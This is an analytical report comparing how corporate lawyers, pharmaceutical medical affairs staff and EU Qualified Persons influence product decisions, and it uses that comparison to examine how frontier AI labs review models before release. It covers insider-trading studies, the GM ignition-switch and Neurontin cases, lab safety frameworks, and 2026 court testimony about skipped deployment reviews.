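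These are lawyers' descriptions of themselves, and the sample is weighted toward powerful ones, since 45% ran their company's legal department. They remembered stopping few deals, perhaps because they rarely resisted, or perhaps because managers dropped illegal plans at the first sign of a lawyer's disapproval or never proposed them.

### What changes when a lawyer must approve

Insider trading is one way to measure some of this influence. Directors and senior officers often know things about their company that the market doesn't, so many companies restrict when these insiders can trade around events such as earnings announcements. Some also require the general counsel to approve each trade. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, compared insiders' profits under different policies. A 2008 draft used the policies of 260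 US companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*.

About 80% of the companies required the general counsel to approve insiders' trades. After adjustment for risk, these trades lost 0.01% a day, while insiders' trades at the other companies earned 0.03% a day. The gap of 0.04 percentage points a day adds up to 7.2% over the 180 days after a trade.

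The restricted periods did little on their own. About 24% of insider trades took place during them, and those trades were more profitable than trades at other times. Within the restricted periods, trades earned 0.06% a day without the lawyer's approval and lost 0.01% with it, a gap of 12.6% over 180 days. A written rule seems to have worked only when a particular person had to apply it to each trade. If that carries over to frontier labs, a safety framework will affect launches more when someone has to approve each one.

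To test whether companies that require approval simply have more honest insiders, Jagolinzer and colleagues looked at insiders' profits in earlier periods and found that they weren't smaller at these companies. Insiders there also had more private information to exploit, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain their lower profits. But if a company tightened several controls in the same year, the comparison can't separate their effects. The profits also don't show how many trades the lawyers refused and how many the insiders never requested because they expected a refusal.

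In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) looked at a broader range of misconduct, using data on more than 3,000 large and medium-sized US companies from 1995 to 2012. They defined an "executive lawyer" as a general counsel who was among the company's best-paid officers, and compared 536 companies that hired one with 792 similar companies that did not.

After the hire, compliance failures (accounting violations and alleged insider trading) fell by about 50% relative to the comparison group. Monitoring failures, measured by securities fraud cases and other lawsuits, fell by 32%. Most companies had no violation to begin with, so the absolute declines were smaller. Accounting violations, for example, fell by about three percentage points, from about 6.5%.

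Morse and colleagues then asked whether lawyers monitor less when their own wealth depends on the share price. Because pay varies with the kind of company, they compared lawyers hired from other corporations with lawyers hired from law firms, rather than well-paid lawyers with badly paid ones. They assumed that lawyers fresh from a law firm would take longer to let equity pay distract them from legal risk. They also adjusted for the chief executive's equity incentives.

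Researchers found that hiring an executive lawyer typically reduced securities fraud by 31.4%, but by only 6.6% when the lawyer had high equity incentives, meaning about $22,000 more than average in personal gain for each 1% rise in the share price. They found no such weakening in compliance work, where the lawyer has to sign off and faces personal liability. Frontier labs often pay senior staff partly in equity, so the finding suggests their lawyers will be most dependable where they have to sign off.

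These results have weaknesses too. The data include only violations that regulators or plaintiffs noticed, so a skilled lawyer may reduce the count by making violations harder to notice as well as by preventing them. Companies also choose when to hire a senior lawyer. Morse and colleagues think this leads them to underestimate the effect, because a company expecting trouble is more likely to hire one. But a company recovering from a scandal might hire a lawyer and clean up for other reasons at the same time. The researchers found no simultaneous changes in governance by boards and shareholders, but the chief executive might still have resolved to behave better. The result on equity pay also depends on their assumption about law-firm recruits, and it was not statistically significant for general lawsuits in their strictest test.

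Neither study measured whether a lawyer changed a product. The legal scholar Sung Hui Kim reviewed the wider research in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021). *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role* quotes her conclusion that general counsel are on balance effective at preventing serious illegality but tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. Many of the launches that worry people at frontier labs would be legal, and so outside the area where she found counsel effective.

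### The General Motors ignition switch

Lawyers can know the relevant facts and have senior management's trust and still fail to stop harm. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags.

GM commissioned Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken a decade to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. In 2006 the same engineer authorised a stronger switch without changing the part number, so for years investigators couldn't understand why older cars with supposedly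 identical switches had a much worse accident record.

GM's in-house lawyers encountered the switch defect through lawsuits, as members of the committees that decided whether to settle claims over crashes in which the airbags had not opened. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that the company might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem so long. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that the company's own lawyers then asked for another investigation, but the engineer assigned to it doubted that the switch was to blame, and the investigation stalled for two years.

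In 2015, the legal ethics scholar W. Bradley Wendel reviewed the Valukas report for Jotwell, an online law journal. Lawyers who asked why there had been no recall heard that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the issue and were doing everything they could. The lawyers did not alert the general counsel, even though they were experienced and trusted and some ran committees that made recall decisions. Wendel suggests they thought like litigators, whose job is to defend each claim, when the company also needed advisers who would ask whether the cars should stay on the road.

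In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and saw that they were different. GM did not begin the recall until ten months later, in February 2014. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin* (2014), the general counsel said he first heard of the defect that month and would have acted sooner if he had known. Millikin had an obvious reason to say so, but Valukas also cleared him. If his account is true, a report to him in 2011 might have brought the recall forward by more than two years.

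GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The article also quotes Valukas as complaining that the ignition switch had passed through so many committees that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable."

*A Failure to Start*, an article in the in-house lawyers' professional association magazine, ACC Docket, defends some of GM's lawyers. It points out that GM's written guidance on reporting upward concerned violations of law, and it was not clear before about 2011 that the defect violated any. A slow rise in one kind of claim is also hard to distinguish from chance in a company that receives hundreds of claims a year. These arguments are good for the early years but much weaker for the period after outside counsel explicitly warned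 GM about the delay.

Other critics thought Valukas had been too kind. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges and said it left out crucial evidence about senior management. In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the safety regulator and had misled consumers, and it agreed to pay $900 million (Justice Department, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, 2015). GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, while Automotive Fleet reported 124.

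Millikin responded by requiring lawyers to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before they settled it or went to trial. Before the scandal, a junior lawyer had to decide that a problem was bad enough to bother the general counsel, which took courage. The new rule removed that decision for these cases. A frontier lab could copy the rule by sending its general counsel every report of serious harm from a model.

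### When release questions become legal questions

In-house counsel have the most influence where the law is clear, but many release decisions involve no clear law. A lab may have to decide whether a model gives too much help to someone planning a biological attack, or whether outside testers need two weeks or two months. A lawyer can estimate the risk of a lawsuit, but managers often decide whether to accept it. On these questions lawyers are advisers like any others, though they often have better access to executives.

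New statutes are turning some release questions into legal questions for in-house counsel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it launches a new frontier model.

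Suppose an executive wants to launch a model a week early by skipping a test that the lab's framework promises. In 2025 a lawyer could have warned that someone might call the published promise deceptive, but in 2026 the lawyer can say that skipping the test would break a California statute. The statute makes it easier for the lawyer to refuse clearance, and breaking it would meet one of the conditions for reporting upward under Rule 1.13.

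The requirement of substantial injury to the company is harder to meet. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the provision covers. The lawyer would have to argue that a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, or the publicity, would do more damage than the fine.

European law has larger penalties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so a lawyer can now warn that a badly prepared launch might have to be reversed.

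SB 53 also gives some governance and technical safety staff a way to report concerns to the board without going through a lawyer. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

The statutes still leave companies much discretion. SB 53 sets no level of danger above which a lab may not release a model, so a lab can comply with a weak framework. A lawyer who will have to defend the company if it is accused of breaking its promises has a reason to replace "will" with "may" in the framework's next version. The EU duties depend less on a lab's own promises, but lawyers and regulators can disagree about how much a company must do to reduce a risk.

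If the lab in the example runs the test after all and launches a week later, the governance staff who wrote the promise and the lawyer who insisted on it together caused the delay.

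## Pharmaceutical medical affairs and sign-off required by law

Company lawyers can refuse firmly only when a law supports them, and few laws address whether an AI model should launch. Drug laws do control the product itself. A regulator must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, and in the European Union a named person must certify every batch. Drug companies also have medical affairs departments, whose scientists can neither approve a drug nor certify a batch. They more closely resemble most policy and governance staff at frontier labs, because they know the product well, discuss it with outsiders and are meant to be independent of the people who sell it.

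### What medical affairs does

The most visible people in medical affairs are medical science liaisons. They usually have a doctorate or a degree in medicine or pharmacy, and visit specialists to discuss trial results, hear about problems in practice and support new studies. Their colleagues at head office answer doctors' questions, plan publications, award grants and run trials of drugs already on the market. *Fostering Competence in Medicines Development* traces medical affairs departments to regulations that separated medical from commercial work. Many companies later also made these departments responsible for finding new uses for existing drugs, so that research departments could concentrate on new products.

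Medical affairs also helps check advertising. At most large companies, a draft brochure goes through medical, legal and regulatory review. Someone with medical training checks that the studies support the claims, a lawyer looks for legal risk, and a regulatory specialist compares the text with the drug's approved label. A medical reviewer who objects can delay the brochure, but the drug stays on sale.

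The regulator decides whether a company may sell a drug. In the United States, the company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective for each intended use, as a federal court explained in *U.S. ex rel. Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2001). Medical affairs may contribute evidence, but it cannot grant or withhold approval.

Approval covers particular uses of a drug. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes if they think it will help, which is called off-label prescribing. The company generally may not promote it for those purposes.

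### Keeping science apart from sales

If a doctor asks, without prompting, about an unapproved use, a liaison can answer with the evidence, but a sales representative has to pass the question on. An agreement between AstraZeneca and the US government, reproduced by Law Insider, required a central system through which representatives could send doctors' inquiries to medical affairs.

This extra freedom is hard to justify if the liaison gains from the sale. *Promoting Best Practices for Medical Science Liaisons* (Theron, Britland et al., 2021), a position statement from four professional bodies, therefore recommends that liaisons have no sales targets and choose which doctors to see by their expertise, not by how much they might prescribe. It "very strongly" recommends that liaisons report to medical affairs. A liaison and a sales representative should normally visit a doctor together only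 for introductions. The liaison should leave if the conversation turns commercial, and the representative should leave if it turns to off-label use.

The separation is far from complete. Theron and colleagues allow liaisons to share what they learn from doctors with marketing staff, who can use it in brand and launch plans. Liaisons may also share their visit schedules with sales colleagues. Some companies have created jobs that mix medical and sales duties, which Theron and colleagues regret. Their statement is a set of recommendations written by members of the profession for their own profession. They call their review "unbiased" and "commercial-free", but all six worked for drug companies.

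Companies in Japan set up independent medical affairs departments only after a series of scandals, which began in 2012, over dealings between doctors and sales departments in clinical trials. Maeda (2021), in *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan*, describes the separation as enforced.

### Neurontin

Parke-Davis, a division of the American drug maker Warner-Lambert, used its medical liaisons to sell drugs in the 1990s. The FDA had approved its drug Neurontin in December 1993 only as an add-on to other epilepsy drugs. The company promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. It also promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected.

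According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), Warner-Lambert decided not to apply for approval of the new uses because it was developing a successor drug. Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon, and approval for more uses would have let cheap generic copies compete with the successor.

David Franklin, a biologist and former research fellow at Harvard Medical School, worked for Parke-Davis as a medical liaison for about five months in 1996. *Neurontin and Off-Label Marketing* (Krautkramer, 2006) reports that before offering him the job, the company asked whether he had difficulty working in gray areas or bending rules. In training, someone warned him never to put anything about off-label uses in writing.

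Franklin later alleged that the liaisons worked entirely in sales and promotion, although liaisons ordinarily had links to a company's research division. He said they were instructed to pose as researchers and make exaggerated or false claims about the drug. They were to tell doctors that patients could take up to 4,800 milligrams a day, when the FDA had approved no more than 1,800. When a doctor asked whether public insurance would pay, they were to explain how to hide that the prescription was off-label.

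The company trained its liaisons on the ban on off-label promotion, but after one session an executive reportedly told them to see doctors one to one, "holding their hand and whispering in their ear". The trade magazine MM+M reported that the same executive did not want to hear "that safety crap".

Franklin took his concerns to his superiors, who put him off. He showed his boss an article about a child whose behaviour had worsened on Neurontin. By Franklin's account, the boss laughed and said the doctor should not have used the drug off-label. The Vindicator's *Drug makers' tactics questioned* reports that Franklin also alleged a medical director at the company had called its conduct "brazenly criminal". If that is true, the campaign continued even though a senior person on the medical side understood the problem.

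In August 1996 Franklin sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did not cover Neurontin's off-label uses. Franklin argued that the company had caused false claims for payment by persuading doctors to prescribe the drug for those uses. The case stayed secret until December 1999 while the government considered whether to join it.

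Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought in 2000, agreed in May 2004 to plead guilty to two criminal counts and pay $430 million. Of this, $240 million was a criminal fine and $152 million compensated federal and state Medicaid programmes. The remaining $38 million settled consumer claims and funded a programme to counter the effects of the marketing. Franklin received about $24.6 million.

The penalty was modest relative to Neurontin's revenue. Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004) put it at about nine weeks of US sales. According to Pfizer's court papers, cited by Krautkramer, more than 78% of Neurontin prescriptions in 2000 were for unapproved uses. The Department of Justice acknowledged that illegal marketing did not cause all of these prescriptions, because some doctors would have tried the drug on their own judgement.

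Many details of the liaisons' instructions come from Franklin, who stood to gain from the case, and the court in 2001 had to assume that his allegations were true. The government's account of the settlement supports his central allegation. According to that account, Warner-Lambert promoted off-label uses through liaisons who often falsely presented themselves as experts in a particular disease.

Researchers who studied the company's internal documents also concluded that it extensively used medical education and research to promote the drug (UCSF, 2006). One example was STEPS, a trial with 772 investigators that Parke-Davis ran after the drug was approved. According to *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* in Psychiatric News, several of the company's plans treated the trial itself, rather than its expected findings, as a marketing tool.

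### Integrity agreements

The California Attorney General noted that, as part of the settlement, Pfizer and Warner-Lambert signed a corporate integrity agreement, which is a contract with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The company accepts several years of extra rules, monitoring and reporting, and the inspector general agrees not to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. Exclusion would ruin most large drug makers, so the inspector general can obtain promises that ordinary regulation doesn't require.

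Some of these promises concern the boundary between science and sales. Pfizer signed another agreement in 2009 that required lawyers or compliance staff to spend whole days with sales representatives and watch all their meetings with doctors, according to MM+M (2009). It also required Pfizer to monitor consulting arrangements, publications and education grants run from its headquarters. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Record-Breaking $2.3 Bil. Settlement with DoJ Imposes New Restrictions* (2009) reported that the agreement required a review of representatives' pay and a "needs assessment" for publications.

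Agreements with other companies have changed employees' pay and how the companies may entertain doctors. Pink Sheet's *Par's Off-Label Plea Deal Includes Clawback For Execs' Pay* describes an agreement with Par that put executives' pay at risk if they took part in significant misconduct and restricted incentive pay for sales representatives. The law firm Sidley (2020) described one that banned alcohol and restaurant venues for the promotional talks companies pay doctors to give. The inspector general's 2024 *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with QOL Medical binds the company's chief executive, Frederick Cooper, by name.

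Pfizer's record gives reason to doubt how well the agreements work. *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History* reported that the company would pay $2.3 billion for illegally promoting other drugs. Pfizer's 2009 *Corporate Integrity Agreement* shows that the company still had duties under its 2004 agreement when it signed the new one. It later signed another after a $23.85 million settlement over kickbacks.

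Arnold & Porter (2014), another law firm, reported that some critics call these agreements a cost of doing business, while the inspector general's office argues that even billion-dollar settlements are not enough to change a company's culture without them. Repeat offences show that a company can still be willing to break the same rules after years of close supervision. They don't prove that the first agreement had no effect, since Pfizer might have behaved worse without it.

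### Does medical affairs serve marketing anyway?

A company could follow every rule on pay and reporting and still use its medical staff to sell. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo argues that this is common. For *Possession*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Ghost-Managed Medicine*, he listened to drug company managers at conferences on "key opinion leaders", the physicians whose views influence their colleagues. Medical science liaisons manage many of the companies' relationships with these physicians. One senior manager of liaisons told her audience, "At the end of the day we do want something from them."

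At one conference, a prominent physician described accidentally seeing a company's plan for managing him, which listed who would meet him, when, and with what expected result. He found this offensive. The managers in the audience proposed alternatives to the word "management", but according to Sismondo, they never suggested changing what they did.

In Sismondo's view, this can mislead doctors even if nobody lies or pays a bribe. Much of what companies tell doctors is sound science, but they choose which sound science to fund, publish and discuss. Another chapter of the book estimates, from the few cases with hard data, that companies' publication plans account for roughly 40% of journal articles mentioning drugs still under patent. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) calls the process "grafting" because companies attach their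 own research to medical science and benefit from its credibility. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (Bernisson and Sismondo, 2024) found 876 contracts that show how the opioid maker Mallinckrodt tried to do this through researchers, publishers and professional societies.

The profession replies that doctors need someone who knows a drug in depth and whose pay does not depend on prescriptions. Theron and colleagues want liaisons to give balanced answers and companies to judge their work by scientific need and the sharing of data. Liaisons also tell the company bad news, and should report any harm to a patient within 24 hours of hearing about it.

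Both sides rely on selective evidence. People who attend conferences on managing opinion leaders are probably more interested in marketing than the average liaison, and companies whose documents become public have usually been in court. The professional bodies mostly describe how liaisons should behave. It would be better to measure how often liaisons give doctors information that loses their employer a sale, but neither Sismondo's chapter nor the position statement does this.

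Sismondo has the stronger argument about the department as a whole. Without sales targets, a liaison earns nothing extra from a prescription, but senior management still sets the department's budget and decides which studies to pay for. A frontier lab could likewise avoid tying its policy researchers' bonuses to launches and still choose which risks they study.

### The person who must certify each batch

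Under European law, a drug manufacturer may not sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it, which gives that person a power that medical affairs lacks. *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains that Directive 2001/83/EC requires every company with a licence to manufacture medicines to name at least one Qualified Person.

The directive also normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, followed by two years' work at a licensed manufacturer, including testing medicines. A longer degree reduces the experience required.

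The regulator has already approved the drug's composition, manufacturing method and test limits. The Qualified Person makes sure the batch complies with that approval and with good manufacturing practice, then records the certification in a register that inspectors can examine. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance on this process. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, Qualified Persons can delegate much of the checking and rely on the company's quality systems, but they need continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

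Suppose a batch of tablets fails a purity test and the managers want to ship it because hospitals are running short. The directive gives them no power to overrule the Qualified Person. They can investigate whether the test went wrong, or ask another Qualified Person, who would take responsibility for the certificate. Depending on employment law, they may be able to dismiss the first Qualified Person, but they can't lawfully sell the batch without certification.

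A Qualified Person also has a personal reason to refuse to sign off. The directive requires member states to enforce the role's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings against that person begin. National law determines any fines, prosecution or claims for damages, so the personal risk varies by country.

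The Qualified Person is responsible only for whether a particular batch was properly made. The company that holds the marketing authorisation is responsible for a drug's performance over its lifetime, according to NSF-DBA's *Draft Annex 16* (2013), a consultancy's note on an earlier draft of the guidance. A Qualified Person who came to believe that an approved drug did more harm than good could tell the regulator, but the job does not include deciding whether the drug should exist.

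### The person responsible for drug safety after launch

Some harms appear only after many patients have taken a drug. The same directive therefore requires a company that markets medicines in the EU to have a Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring). This person, who must live and work in the EU, sets up and maintains the company's monitoring system and acts as a contact for regulators 24 hours a day.

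The required qualifications are less specific than those for batch certification. Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of pharmacovigilance. Someone without basic medical training must have help from a person who has it. The company must also give the person in the post enough authority to influence the company's safety monitoring.

Management can reject this person's advice to strengthen a warning or withdraw a drug, but the company must still, by law, report suspected serious reactions within 15 days and promptly tell regulators about new information that could change the balance of benefits and risks. Regulators can then change the label or suspend sales. EU law puts the main duties and financial penalties on the company and leaves the individual's liability largely to national law.

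### What could carry over to AI labs

Requiring outside approval would change release decisions most, because the chief executive would no longer have the final say. Governance and technical safety staff would then influence releases partly through the evidence they prepared for the regulator, and executives would have a reason to fix problems that might lead the regulator to refuse approval.

The Neurontin case shows a problem with copying drug approval directly. The FDA approved the drug only for the use Parke-Davis had applied for, but the company made much of its money from the drug's other uses. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, many of which its makers discover only after launch. An AI regulator would probably have to judge a model by its dangerous abilities and safeguards instead of approving each use separately.

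Separate pay and reporting lines would be much easier to introduce, since a lab can stop rewarding policy staff for launches without anyone's permission, but they would probably do little on their own. Parke-Davis had staff with scientific titles and training in the rules, but its executives wanted them to sell. Integrity agreements are written on the assumption that someone has to check what staff do, which is why Pfizer had to send compliance staff out with its representatives.

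Some labs already name an officer responsible for their safety framework. A Qualified Person has the further advantage that management cannot lawfully release a batch of drugs without their certificate. They may also fear dismissal less, because every drug manufacturer in the EU needs someone with their qualification. Governance managers at AI labs have no equivalent licence, and only a handful of companies do the same work.

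The Qualified Person's role would be hard to copy in AI because the field has few settled test standards. A drug's approval might require each tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, which any competent laboratory can measure. No comparable number marks the point at which a model gives too much help to someone planning a biological attack. An AI officer with the same legal power would have to either apply the company's own threshold, which the company could rewrite, or choose one personally. Choosing the threshold would give the officer far more power than a Qualified Person has.

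Drugs also change more slowly than AI models. Development often takes a decade or more, and the approved product may then stay the same for years, so the same tests work for batch after batch. Labs release new models every few months and alter them in between, so a certificate could soon apply to a model that nobody was using. Regulators could reduce the problem by specifying which changes need a new certificate, as they do for changes to a drug's manufacture, but the tests would still need updating as models gained new abilities.

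Rejecting a flagship model would also cost a company far more than rejecting one batch of tablets, so executives would have a stronger motive to appoint someone likely to agree with them.

The pharmacovigilance post would be easier to adapt. Its holder needs only a clear definition of the incidents the lab must report, not an agreed threshold for a safe model. A lab could make one governance manager responsible for collecting reports of these incidents and sending them to a regulator, even when executives objected. That manager couldn't stop a launch, but could make it harder for the lab to keep selling a harmful model unchanged.

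## How frontier labs review a model before release

Frontier labs write most of the rules for release review, choose the reviewers and can change both. Even under the new Californian and European laws, the company decides who reviews a model and whose approval it needs. Drug companies have far less freedom, because they cannot lawfully skip batch certification and inspectors can check that it happened.

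### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, two weeks after announcing that it was rewriting the framework. The April 2025 version covers three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

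Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping someone who has basic training make a known biological weapon. It then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards during development as well.

Technical safety staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the report and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by expert testers, before judging whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that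 they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so members cannot block a launch by delaying their recommendation. Leadership appoints members to one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Members who want another term have a reason to avoid annoying the executives whose launches they review. Members must also try to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

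The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But executives can launch a model without the committee's approval. If directors learn of a problem only after the launch, they have to consider withdrawing a product that customers are already using.

Outside organizations do some of the testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator. OpenAI describes such tests as a supplement to its own.

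### Sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Technical safety staff also do the testing at Anthropic, but the chief executive shares the release decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the sign-off that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is a co-founder and the chief science officer, not someone from a separate governance department. His standing lets him argue with the chief executive as a near equal, but he also helps run the research that produces the models.

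Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send a decision to proceed, with the supporting reports, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. Neither body had to approve the launch, but the board could have intervened through its ordinary authority over the chief executive, and the trust through the directors it appoints.

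Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which the company defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). Under version 3.0, from September 2025, staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If the model reaches one, they prepare a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards are good enough. A corporate governance body must accept the safety case before general release.

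The framework doesn't name the person who makes the final decision, and it states no role for the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind has separately described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility. This gives a senior governance figure a seat on a review body, and OpenAI's published procedure doesn't guarantee such a seat. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the council has ever refused a launch that Google's executives wanted.

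### Where policy and governance staff come in

Policy staff have little guaranteed role in setting the thresholds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models used to set them, which are largely technical descriptions of how an attack might work. A biosecurity specialist in product policy could help write a threat model. The chief executive appoints the group's members, who may or may not include policy staff.

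Product policy staff have a clearer way to influence a release through the conditions attached to it. One argument that can satisfy the Safety Advisory Group is "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model are unlikely to misuse it. Measures that support this argument include identity checks, special usage rules for trusted customers and a gradual release to wider groups. Product policy teams do much of this kind of work.

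Suppose a new model reaches the High threshold for biology, testers can still get past its safeguards, and engineers need two more months to fix them. Product policy staff write vetting rules for research institutions, the advisory group judges that the remaining risk is acceptable for those customers, and the chief executive approves a limited release. Without the rules, the model would have stayed inside the company for those two months. The policy team therefore made the release earlier, and counting only the launches it stopped or delayed would miss that influence.

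The formal review does not cover every risk. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company now handles persuasion through rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The people who write and enforce those rules may have more say over persuasion than over biological risks, but they have no required test result to cite when they object to a launch.

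European rules partly reversed that choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers it. The company's approach is still thin, since it calls its work exploratory and suggests that monitoring after launch may suit the risk better than testing beforehand. Lawyers and governance staff could use the code to get the topic back into an official document, but that document doesn't set a firm pre-launch test.

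Governance staff also help produce the published record. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This may be only paperwork, but if the justification does fail, a governance manager can cite it when asking the company to act. For example, OpenAI might write that a launch is acceptable because no known attack defeats a certain filter, and someone might publish such an attack a month later.

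### Two reviews described in court

The best evidence on whether labs carry out the reviews they promise comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Two witnesses described problems with the Deployment Safety Board, an older review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch, she did not think the model posed a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, because the company would need reliable review processes as its models became more powerful.

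Microsoft's account supports her on the main point. When a former OpenAI researcher raised the tests in India in 2024, Microsoft first told the New York Times that the tests had used no OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that they had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only later. Nobody has shown that a policy or governance team changed that deployment.

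The other witness was Mira Murati, who sent a model to the same board after Altman told her that the lawyers saw no need. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No", according to a Verge report reposted by Techyes. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

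Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present herself as a safety campaigner, which makes her account a little more credible on this point. She was still describing a former boss she had fallen out with. *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that she said he "undermined" her.

In its defence, OpenAI reportedly focused mainly on Musk, arguing that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI business. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility. Murati's account could be true even if OpenAI was right about Musk's motives.

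Her testimony covers whether the model went to the board, but not whether the board then asked for changes. She and Kwon could have had a large influence on the release itself, or none.

In both cases the problem arose before the review began, because a partner deployed one model too early and someone claimed that the other was exempt. OpenAI's current rules partly address this. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. An employee who asked for a summary and found none existed would have grounds for a complaint. But the framework still allows a chief executive who wants to avoid the group to make the decision without it.

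### Who can change the rules

A reviewer who relies on a company rule to oppose a launch can lose the argument if the chief executive decides that the launch satisfies the rule, or if the company changes the rule.

OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in a given area without comparable safeguards. The adjustment would apply only to that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

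The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help, and its customers still have to put up with the refusals. The company also says it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

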